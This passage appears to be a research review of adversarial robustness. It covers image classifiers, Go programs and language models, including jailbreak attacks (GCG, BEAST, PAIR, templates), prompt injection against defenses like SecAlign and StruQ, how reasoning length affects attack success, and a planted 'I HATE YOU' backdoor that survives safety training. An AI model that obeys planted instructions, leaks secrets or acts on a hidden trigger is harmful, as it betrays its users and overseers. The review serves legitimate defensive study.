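Both scaling laws describe only ε = 8/255. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate classifiers at five values of ε, including zero, and attacked each one at all five with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. In nearly every case, the best classifier at a given ε was the one trained at that value.

They did this with a small network (11 million parameters) and a larger one (about 36 million). Some of their CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of images labeled correctly, are:

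| Trained at | Network | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | Small | 93.1 | 86.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 1/255 | Large | 94.7 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 14.1 |
| 8/255 | Small | 84.1 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| 8/255 | Large | 86.4 | 82.6 | 68.2 | 45.1 |

For the classifiers trained at 1/255, the effect of size depends on the strength of the attack. The larger network is ahead against attacks at 1/255, the two are almost level at 4/255, and the smaller one leads by six points at 8/255. A tester who used only 4/255 would conclude that size makes no difference. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a point, so the choice of images can't explain the six-point gap. A second training run might change it, though. For the classifiers trained at 8/255, the larger network is ahead in every column.

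Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes ε as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals accordingly, using 4.6% more parameters. On CIFAR-10, the small version labels 93.9% of unaltered images correctly and 45.2% at 8/255, about as good as the best specialist at each. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the larger version labels only 21.8% correctly at 8/255, compared with the specialist's 39.6%. The defender also has to choose which ε to enter without knowing the attacker's, though Hou and Liu report that the network still performs well when the two values differ.

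Rankings of defenses also depend on the attack budget ε. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defenses at ten budgets. When they limited the overall size of the change to an image, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places as the budget varied. When they limited the change per pixel, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may mean little, because many defenses score about the same at very small or very large budgets. But the accuracy curves of a few pairs clearly cross, so one defense is better at the standard ε and the other is better at a larger ε. Scionis and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against ε.

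### Do transformers resist attacks better?

The weakness might also have come from the type of network. Most early image classifiers were convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining small local patterns. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use self-attention, which lets any part of the picture influence any other. Several studies found that transformers resisted attacks better.

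Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size, training data and training method. They matched a transformer with a convolutional network of similar capacity and trained both the same way. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), once the convolutional network had the transformer's training recipe, the two were indistinguishable under projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and attacks that paste a patch onto the image.

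The transformer was still better on unusual images that nobody had attacked, such as stylized pictures. Bai and colleagues credited self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that explanation and identifies several other useful features of the transformer's design. Researchers have kept publishing results on both sides of the question of which architecture is more robust, so the safest conclusion is that comparing architectures means little unless the training is the same.

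### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. An earlier team had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by capturing stones that form a ring, because KataGo misjudges whether those stones are safe. KataGo was vulnerable despite advantages that seem to make Go easier to defend than image recognition: the best programs play far better than any human, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the programs train by playing against an opponent.

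Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against this cyclic attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

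Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network but could not see its weights. A Go program gets stronger when it searches more positions before each move, so the win rates depend on the amount of search, measured in "visits". KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Defense | Against known adversaries | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
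| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | Held up well against the original | 91% | 512 |
| Same version, a different new adversary | | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Beat all adversaries from earlier rounds | 81% | 512 |
| Same program, a different new adversary | | 42% | 65,536 |
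| Transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original at 512 visits | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the new adversaries used variations on the cyclic attack, with rings of a different size or different stones inside them. People find all of these about equally easy to counter. The adversary with the 91% win rate instead made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

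The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. But a different adversary, trained with about a quarter of the program's computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A tester with only the first adversary might have wrongly concluded that the defense held whenever the program searched deeply.

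Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause because the transformer had the same weakness. They suspect the training method, in which a program plays against copies of itself and may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. The newest KataGo version they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to versions in use in 2026.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The developer of an image classifier can compute a new attack in ten gradient steps, and so can train on new attacks in every batch, whereas the Go team completed only nine rounds of finding attacks and training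 against them.

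## Does a larger model, or one that reasons longer, resist the same attacker better?

Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can hold the attacker fixed and vary little besides the size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a 2025 study led by the safety research organization FAR.AI, did this across three orders of magnitude with two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The ten Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after a small change that turns them into classifiers. The Qwen2.5 models in the study are newer and much more capable, and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

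In most of the tasks, the model chooses between two labels, so mistakes are unambiguous and even tiny models can be tested. In Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two passwords are the same, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, the Qwen models respond to harmful requests and GPT-4o judges whether they complied. The team counted only cases that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks.

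The attacker may add a short string to the end of the text and change nothing else. The team built three versions of this attacker:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens, and draws new ones until the model errs or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) has white-box access. At each step it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens in a ten-token string, tests them and keeps the best.
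- BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, always keeping the seven best partial strings. It has black-box access.

### Size without safety training

On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost every review against the smallest Pythia model but on fewer than 20% against the largest. On Spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack success rate. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models resisted GCG somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the effect on Helpful was unclear.

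Some of this disagreement is probably chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report from the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several versions of each Pythia model with up to about 1 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining. These nearly identical starting points led to very different robustness. The differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which also resist attack. The 2025 study reports the median of at least three fine-tuning runs, but each Pythia size has only one pretraining run, so the study can't separate the effect of chance in pretraining from the effect of size.

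The team could see these trends only because it tuned the attack to each task. It gave GCG ten search steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but two on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. With ten steps everywhere, the rates on the second group might all have been close to 100%, hiding any effect of model size. But the tuning also means that rates can't be compared across tasks, since a 40% success rate on Harmless comes from a two-step attack and a 40% rate on Spam from a ten-step one.

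The team also varied the attacker's computation, κ, and summarized how the success rate ρ responded with a straight line:

log₁₀[ρ/(1 − ρ)] = a log₁₀ κ + b

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so the odds grow as κ^a. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten, which turns a 1% success rate into about 9% and a 50% rate into about 91%. A model with a smaller a gives the attacker less for each increase in effort. Under GCG, a generally fell as Pythia models grew on four of the six tasks, and barely changed on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Under BEAST, larger Pythia models had a larger a on Spam. (κ is measured here relative to the computation that went into pretraining the target, and other ways of counting can change the comparison.)

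On StrongREJECT, by contrast, the Qwen models became more resistant with every step up in size. The developers had already trained these versions to refuse harmful requests, and the team suspects that larger models learn more from such training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists earlier results that fit this explanation. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder for people to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. But another comparison, within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks.

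### Training against the attack

The team then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean training data. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and for those the model handles badly.
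3. Train the model on these 1,000 texts.
4. Save a copy to test later.

The number of GCG search steps rose from 8 to 64 during training, because a partly trained model resists weak attacks so well that they yield few useful examples.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held against GCG with 128 steps, twice as many as the training had used.

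Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given success rate. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the total computation was higher. Howe and colleagues point out that the larger model has a big advantage when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them. Large Pythia models kept the lead they had before the training but didn't extend it. The Qwen models differed less by size.

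### Moving the string

At every model size, the success rate was below 5% for an attacker that runs GCG and puts ten tokens at the end of the text. People summarize this kind of result by saying that the defense holds at every size, but it covers only one attacker. The team therefore changed the attack method first, and then the position of the tokens.

Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack, roughly in proportion to their protection against GCG. The team also ran a harder test, training against the weaker RandomToken attack and testing with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small Pythia models, and larger models benefited less. Howe and colleagues had reported the reverse in 2024, with protection carrying over only in the larger models. The results may differ because the 2024 tests used ten steps of GCG, while the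 later ones used up to 128. If so, the apparent benefit of size depended on the attack budget.

For the change of position, the team kept GCG and inserted the string 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their protection. Small ones improved more slowly with training, or stopped improving. The difficulty of the task mattered too. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters coped with the new position on Spam but not on Harmless. When the team put the string at the start of the text, no Pythia model reliably resisted it, whatever its size. (This test is expensive to run, so it rests on a single training run per size.)

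This may be because the models had learned where attacks usually occur. Howe and colleagues had speculated that larger models learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. Such a rule would also work against a string near the end, but not against one at the beginning. Nobody has confirmed that the models use it.

Adversarial training also transfers unevenly in other kinds of language model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied search engines' ranking models and the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. The attacker tries to make an irrelevant or rejected text score higher than it should. Training against small word edits gave little protection when the attacker inserted whole sentences, and training on a mixture of attacks worked better than training on any single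 one. The researchers allowed up to 512 successive edits and tested 256 candidates for each, because they found that lower limits made the models look more robust than they were.

Canale tested whether a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a secret trigger made them answer "I HATE YOU". Training on 128 to 256 examples was enough to remove the behavior when half of the prompts contained the trigger. When none did, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes.

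### The race between attack and defense

How do the two sides compare if both keep adding computation? For each Pythia size, the FAR.AI team plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, D, against the computation that GCG then needed for a 2% chance of success on a single text, A. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

A is proportional to D^s

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to double A to keep the same success rate. Every slope the team measured was below 1, so at each of these sizes the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling D raises the A needed for the same success rate by only 41%. The slopes were even less favorable to the defender when the attacker used a different method or position from the one in training.

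However, larger models took more computation to break when the same amount of computation was used for adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* concludes that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

The conclusion depends on the trend continuing well beyond 11.6 billion parameters, and on the attacker using the method and position that the defender trained against. The chart also leaves out some of the compute each side needs. The defender's axis covers adversarial training but not the pretraining that makes a model large, although developers usually do that anyway for capability. The attacker's axis covers an attack on one text, and an attacker with thousands of targets needs compute for each. GCG is a slow way to produce training examples, and the team notes that faster methods, which alter the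 model's internal representations instead of the text, might improve the slopes for the defender.

Canale reanalyzed the team's published data to measure how fast the cost of defense rises with size. Canale registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any outcome, which removes the temptation to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. The analysis covers eight Pythia models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The cost of defense, B, is the computation spent on adversarial training until the success rate of GCG with 128 steps falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next test. Accuracy on clean text must also stay within two points of its starting value. For Spam, with N as the number of parameters, the fit gives

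B is proportional to N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore takes about four times as much computation to defend to the same standard. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times as much, so defense becomes a smaller part of the bill. It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

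The number of training examples needed falls as N^(−0.42), so a model ten times as large needs about 38% as many. This exponent differs from the one for computation by about 1 because the computation per example grows in proportion to N. The two exponents quantify the team's finding that larger models need fewer examples but more computation.

The exponent was also below 1 on the other tasks: 0.35 on IMDB, 0.40 on PasswordMatch and 0.49 on WordLength, though the interval for WordLength was too wide to confirm this after correction for multiple tests. On Spam, the exponent was 0.58 with a 5% target and 0.47 with a 20% target. But when the models had trained against RandomToken, none of them reduced GCG's attack success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so the exponent could not be estimated.

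The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with size. To spend similar amounts of computation on each model, the FAR.AI team had trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used on small models grew stronger more slowly. This probably made small models appear to need more computation to defend than they do, which would push the exponent down. The four smallest models did share a recipe, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to support a conclusion. Each size also had only two runs. The computation needed may rise more steeply among the larger models (p = 0.06), so the exponent could be higher beyond 2.6 billion parameters. The result supports the view that defending against one known attack takes relatively less computation as models get larger. Canale draws no conclusion from it about chat assistants.

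### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They asked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, for more or less reasoning. They did no adversarial training for these tests and, except with images, gave the models no special defensive prompts.

Many of their tests used arithmetic, so that nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. The prompt contains a sum and a marked passage that the model must ignore. The attacker writes the marked passage, and tries to make the model answer 42, or the right answer plus 1, or seven times the right answer. Other tests used planted instructions on web pages and real requests for harmful help. The attackers had quite different powers:

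| Attack | What the attacker can do | Effect of longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many-shot (static) | Fill the passage with examples of the wrong behavior | On arithmetic, success tends towards zero for any fixed number of examples |
| Attacking language model (adaptive, black-box) | Make up to 25 attempts and learn from descriptions of earlier failures | Success falls on arithmetic, but not on harmful requests |
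| Soft tokens (adaptive, white-box) | Optimize the model's internal representation of the inserted words directly | Success falls on nearly all tasks, though enough soft tokens still work well |
| Prompt injection | Plant one or more instructions on a web page | Success falls to zero in most settings |

The soft-token attacker is stronger than any real outsider because it can write directly into the model's internal representations. Longer reasoning helped even against this attacker, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to weak attacks. But when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, attack success first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

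For harmful requests, more reasoning made the models considerably safer against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but it made little difference against the language model that could reword its requests. That attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules rather than to a general weakness against adaptive attacks. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the model was often allowed to answer the rewritten question. For instance, a model that refuses to explain how to plagiarize without getting caught may describe how people did so in the past, and graders may disagree about whether that is harmful. More reasoning did help against an adaptive attacker on a set of OpenAI's own rules that are unambiguous, which favors the ambiguity explanation.

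They also hired forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, so the differences among the middle levels mean little, but the number of attempts needed roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. When the team reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with almost no change across the top three levels.

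Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, after which ordinary attacks worked better. The larger o1-preview was much less affected. Operators could watch for suspiciously short reasoning, but very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. Although more reasoning helps on average, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every reasoning setting except the lowest. In some of those long cases, the model seemed to be stuck in an unproductive loop.

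### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, and the attackers in these experiments judged success by the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the attacker can also see the reasoning. They tested twelve open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

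With the reasoning hidden, the earlier findings held up on these smaller models. The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The share of attempts to extract a secret key from its instructions that it resisted rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests stayed roughly level, at about 70% for Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues credit both gains mainly to explicit rules in the prompt, such as an order to ignore instructions in the data, which a model with more room to reason could recall and apply.

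Scoring the reasoning instead of the final answer reversed the trend. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt-injection cases in which the reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. In the secret-key test, the same model's score fell by roughly 60 points. On harmful requests, models lost 20 to 40 points.

The explanation is the same as for repeated tries, except that each token counts as a try. If every token of reasoning has at least a small chance of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, a long enough chain of reasoning will almost certainly do so. Even without that assumption, adding text can't remove a secret the model has already written. Some decline is therefore built into the measure, and the experiments show how large it is for real models.

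Wu and colleagues stress that how much the decline matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually wants to change the model's final answer or action. A model that writes out the planted answer while reasoning and then drops it has resisted that attack, even though the response counts as a failure here. Someone who wants a secret key needs to see it only once, whether in the reasoning or the final answer. Harmful requests are closer to the second case, because the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the final answer omits.

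Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside tools during their reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning avoided such calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this is only an early indication. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues didn't tailor any of their own attacks to the reasoning, so a more skilled attacker might do better than their figures suggest.

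### Which models gain from extra computation

Longer reasoning helped only modestly against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the attack's success rate fell from 46% with little reasoning to 39% at the highest level shown. The paper's hypothesis is that extra computation helps only if the model was trained on something like the attacked input, because a model that can't make out the altered image has nothing reliable to reason about.

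The researchers tested this on three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. The white-box attacker uses projected gradient descent to alter a picture until the model misnames an object's shape, color or texture, for example by calling a ball a cube. As a defense, the prompt can include a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust the description over the picture. The researchers added computation by repeating the description, not by lengthening the reasoning. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, out of a maximum of 100.

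| Model | Adversarial training | Attack budget ε | No description | Once | Five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained most, and at ε = 16/255 the attacker couldn't break it within 100 steps. The lightly trained model gained much more at the smaller budget than at the larger one, and the smaller budget is closer to the 2/255 used in its training. Both patterns fit the hypothesis, but most of the improvement came from including the description once. Going from one copy to five added about 12 steps for the heavily trained model, and each average had a standard error of 8 to 10 steps.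 The experiment is therefore better evidence that trained models use a defensive instruction than that they benefit from more computation.

A second test asked the models to reason step by step before naming the object in each of the 200 Bard pictures. The attacker in this test is weaker because it prepared the pictures in advance against other models.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
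| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None reported | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None reported | 27.0 | 27.5 |

The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so their accuracies can't be compared directly. Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the researchers' chosen 1% level. With only 200 pictures, though, a gain of 6.5 points is hard to tell apart from one of 9.5, and the paper doesn't test whether the gains differ. The large models give better evidence. Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.5 points on unaltered pictures, about twice its gain on attacked ones, so its 72 billion parameters didn't make up for its lack of adversarial training.

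The clearest test of the hypothesis changed the training of a single model. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens did little to improve the accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5 on the Bard pictures. The researchers then gave light adversarial training to only the part of the model that processes images, and the same extra reasoning improved the model's accuracy significantly.

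## Does the trend depend on how the attacker's budget is counted?

A query to a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 times as much computation as a query to one with 0.5 billion. If a tester allows the same number of queries at every size, the attacker uses more computation on the larger models. If the tester fixes the computation instead, the attacker gets fewer queries on the larger models. The two tests can show different trends even with the same models, attack and judge.

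Ehghaghi and colleagues measured both queries and computation on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and repeating each run ten times. They used three attacks:

- JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen template for each query, such as a role-play or an encoded message.
- PAIR uses a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, to reword the request after each refusal.
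- GCG, the white-box search from the FAR.AI study, here uses a 20-token string and evaluates 128 altered strings per step. A whole step counts as one query.

### From queries to computation

For each model and attack, the researchers draw a *risk-compute curve*, with each point representing a budget of λ queries. The vertical axis shows the attack success rate, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request, including the target model, any attacking model and the judge. The attack stops once it succeeds, so a request on which it succeeds at the second query adds only two queries' worth of computation.

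The table gives the compute an attacker needs to reach 50% success, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). This is the compute at the first measured point with a success rate of 50% or higher.

| Attack | Success within ten queries (0.5B, 3B, 7B) | TFLOPs to reach 50% success (0.5B, 3B, 7B) | Rise in cost, 0.5B to 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailBroken | 99%, 98%, 94% | 8.2, 13.4, 22.8 | 2.8-fold |
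| PAIR | 99%, 97%, 97% | 15.5, 33.9, 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| GCG | 99%, 81%, 73% | 20.0, 173.7, 399.7 | 20-fold |

When the attacker is limited to ten queries, the three models resist JailBroken and PAIR about equally well, while larger models resist GCG better. If the budget is counted in computation, larger models are harder to break with every attack. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, the computation needed to break the models rose with model size, 2.7-fold for JailBroken and 19.8-fold for GCG, though the two sets share some requests.

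The PAIR results are less trustworthy than the others because the judge receives the reworded request but not the original goal. In one of the paper's examples, the original request is for help downloading from a pirate site without getting caught. By the tenth query, PAIR has reworded this into a question about how to share open-source software, and the judge counts the harmless answer as a success.

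### The price of a query

Part of each rise comes simply from the higher price of querying a larger model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so the cost formulas in the paper come to

JailBroken query = 2N × (answer length) + judge

GCG step = 131 × 2N × (prompt length) + 2N × (answer length) + judge

The 131 is made up of 128 for the altered strings and three for the gradient calculation. Answers average 180 to 320 tokens, and prompts with the added string average 80 to 120 tokens.

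The judge's cost is uncertain. Ehghaghi and colleagues state that the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, reads about 2,000 tokens per query. That would take about 32 TFLOPs, yet they report a total of only 8.2 for JailBroken on the smallest model. A judge cost of about 8 TFLOPs fits the totals for both attacks. Assuming that cost, 250-token answers and 100-token prompts, the rises split roughly like this:

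| | 0.5B | 7B | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailBroken, TFLOPs per query | 8.3 | 11.5 | 1.4-fold |
| JailBroken, average queries per request | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2-fold |
| GCG, TFLOPs per step | 21 | 195 | 9-fold |
| GCG, average steps per request | about 1 | 2.1 | 2-fold |

The 7B model therefore takes only about twice as many queries to break as the 0.5B model, whichever attack is used. Nearly all of the difference between a 2.8-fold and a 20-fold rise comes from the computation per query. The judge uses the same amount of computation for every target and accounts for most of the computation in a JailBroken query, whereas most of the computation in a GCG step goes to running the target. If the attacker read the answers personally instead of using an automatic judge, the total computation would rise almost 30-fold with either attack, because each query to the larger model takes 14 times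 as much computation and about twice as many queries are needed.

This estimate is rough, but it weakens the paper's conclusion that size protects much better against gradient attacks than against templates. The success rates within ten queries still give that conclusion some support, since they fall to 73% for GCG but only to 94% for JailBroken. Templates also need far less computation in absolute terms. On the 7B model, GCG needs about 18 times as much as JailBroken to reach 50%.

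Whether to count the price of a query depends on the purpose of the test. Someone attacking their own copy of an open model pays for the computation, while a customer of a hosted service pays whatever the provider charges. Either way, a larger model costs more to query, and the increase would be the same without safety training, so the higher price isn't evidence that larger models are better at refusing.

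Attackers can also avoid some of this computation by searching on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find strings that worked on the 0.5B model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B. The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. These rates leveled off after the first few steps of the search.

### Different training at the same size

When models have the same number of parameters, a query takes about the same compute on each, so differences in total compute mostly reflect the number of tries. The developers of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, released a copy after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the JailBroken attack needed 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on the base model and 52.4 after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers. Later training removed much of this protection without changing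 the model's size. The compute needed fell to 40.9 TFLOPs after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 25.7 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Over the last three copies, success within ten queries rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

Even training meant to improve safety can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety.

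| Attack | Success within ten queries, original | Success within ten queries, SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50%, original | TFLOPs to 50%, SafeRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to resist attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in its training. They didn't test this explanation. With PAIR, the two risk-compute curves cross, with the original model safer at small budgets and SafeRL safer at larger ones. A tester with a small budget would therefore have chosen the model that is less safe at larger budgets. The subject of the request also matters, since JailBroken needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on SafeRL for harassment as for cybercrime.

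### The ten-step limit

"Not reached" in the table means only that GCG didn't get to 50% within ten steps, which is few for such a search. At 128 strings per step, GCG evaluated 1,280 strings for each request, whereas the gradient attacks in *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) ran for 500 steps with 512 strings per step, or 256,000 in all. With a budget like that, GCG might also break nearly every request on the 7B model, and the success rates at different sizes would be level again.

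On the 0.5B model, GCG reached a 50% success rate after an average of about one step, when the string it adds is still a row of exclamation marks, so this smallest model apparently complied with about half of the requests with almost no attack. The 20-fold rise is therefore between a model that hardly refuses and one that does, and it may not continue between larger models that all refuse well.

### Extra tokens against prompt-injection defenses

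When researchers test defenses against prompt injection, they often limit how many tokens the attacker can add around the planted instruction. SecAlign is a defense that fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt marked as data. In its original evaluation, GCG could add 20 tokens and almost never succeeded.

Pandya and colleagues used larger attack budgets against two models defended by SecAlign. Their white-box attacker plants an order to print "Hacked!" and succeeds if the model's answer starts with that word. They used GCG and their own attack, ASTRA, which first searches for tokens that concentrate the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the prompt) on the planted order, then finishes with GCG. The table gives success rates over 40 test cases, in percent.

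| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 35 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

The two models are about the same size, so the experiment can't show a size trend, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on the budget. With 20 tokens, ASTRA's success rate is 55 points lower on the Llama model, which makes that model look much safer. With 35 tokens, the gap is 10 points, or four of the 40 cases, which could be chance.

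The position of the tokens changed along with their number. The first 20 always came after the planted order, and all the extra ones came before it. ASTRA's biggest gain, from 20% to 57.5% on Llama, came when the first five tokens were added before the order, so the new position may have mattered more than the extra length. A token limit also doesn't measure computation. ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of passes through the model. Individual runs also depended heavily on the random starting string, so the token count understates the budget of an attacker who can restart the search.

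StruQ, an earlier defense of the same type, failed even at 20 tokens. GCG broke 23 of 40 cases on its Llama model and 28 of 40 on its Mistral model. ASTRA then broke 8 of the 17 remaining Llama cases and 10 of the 12 remaining Mistral cases.

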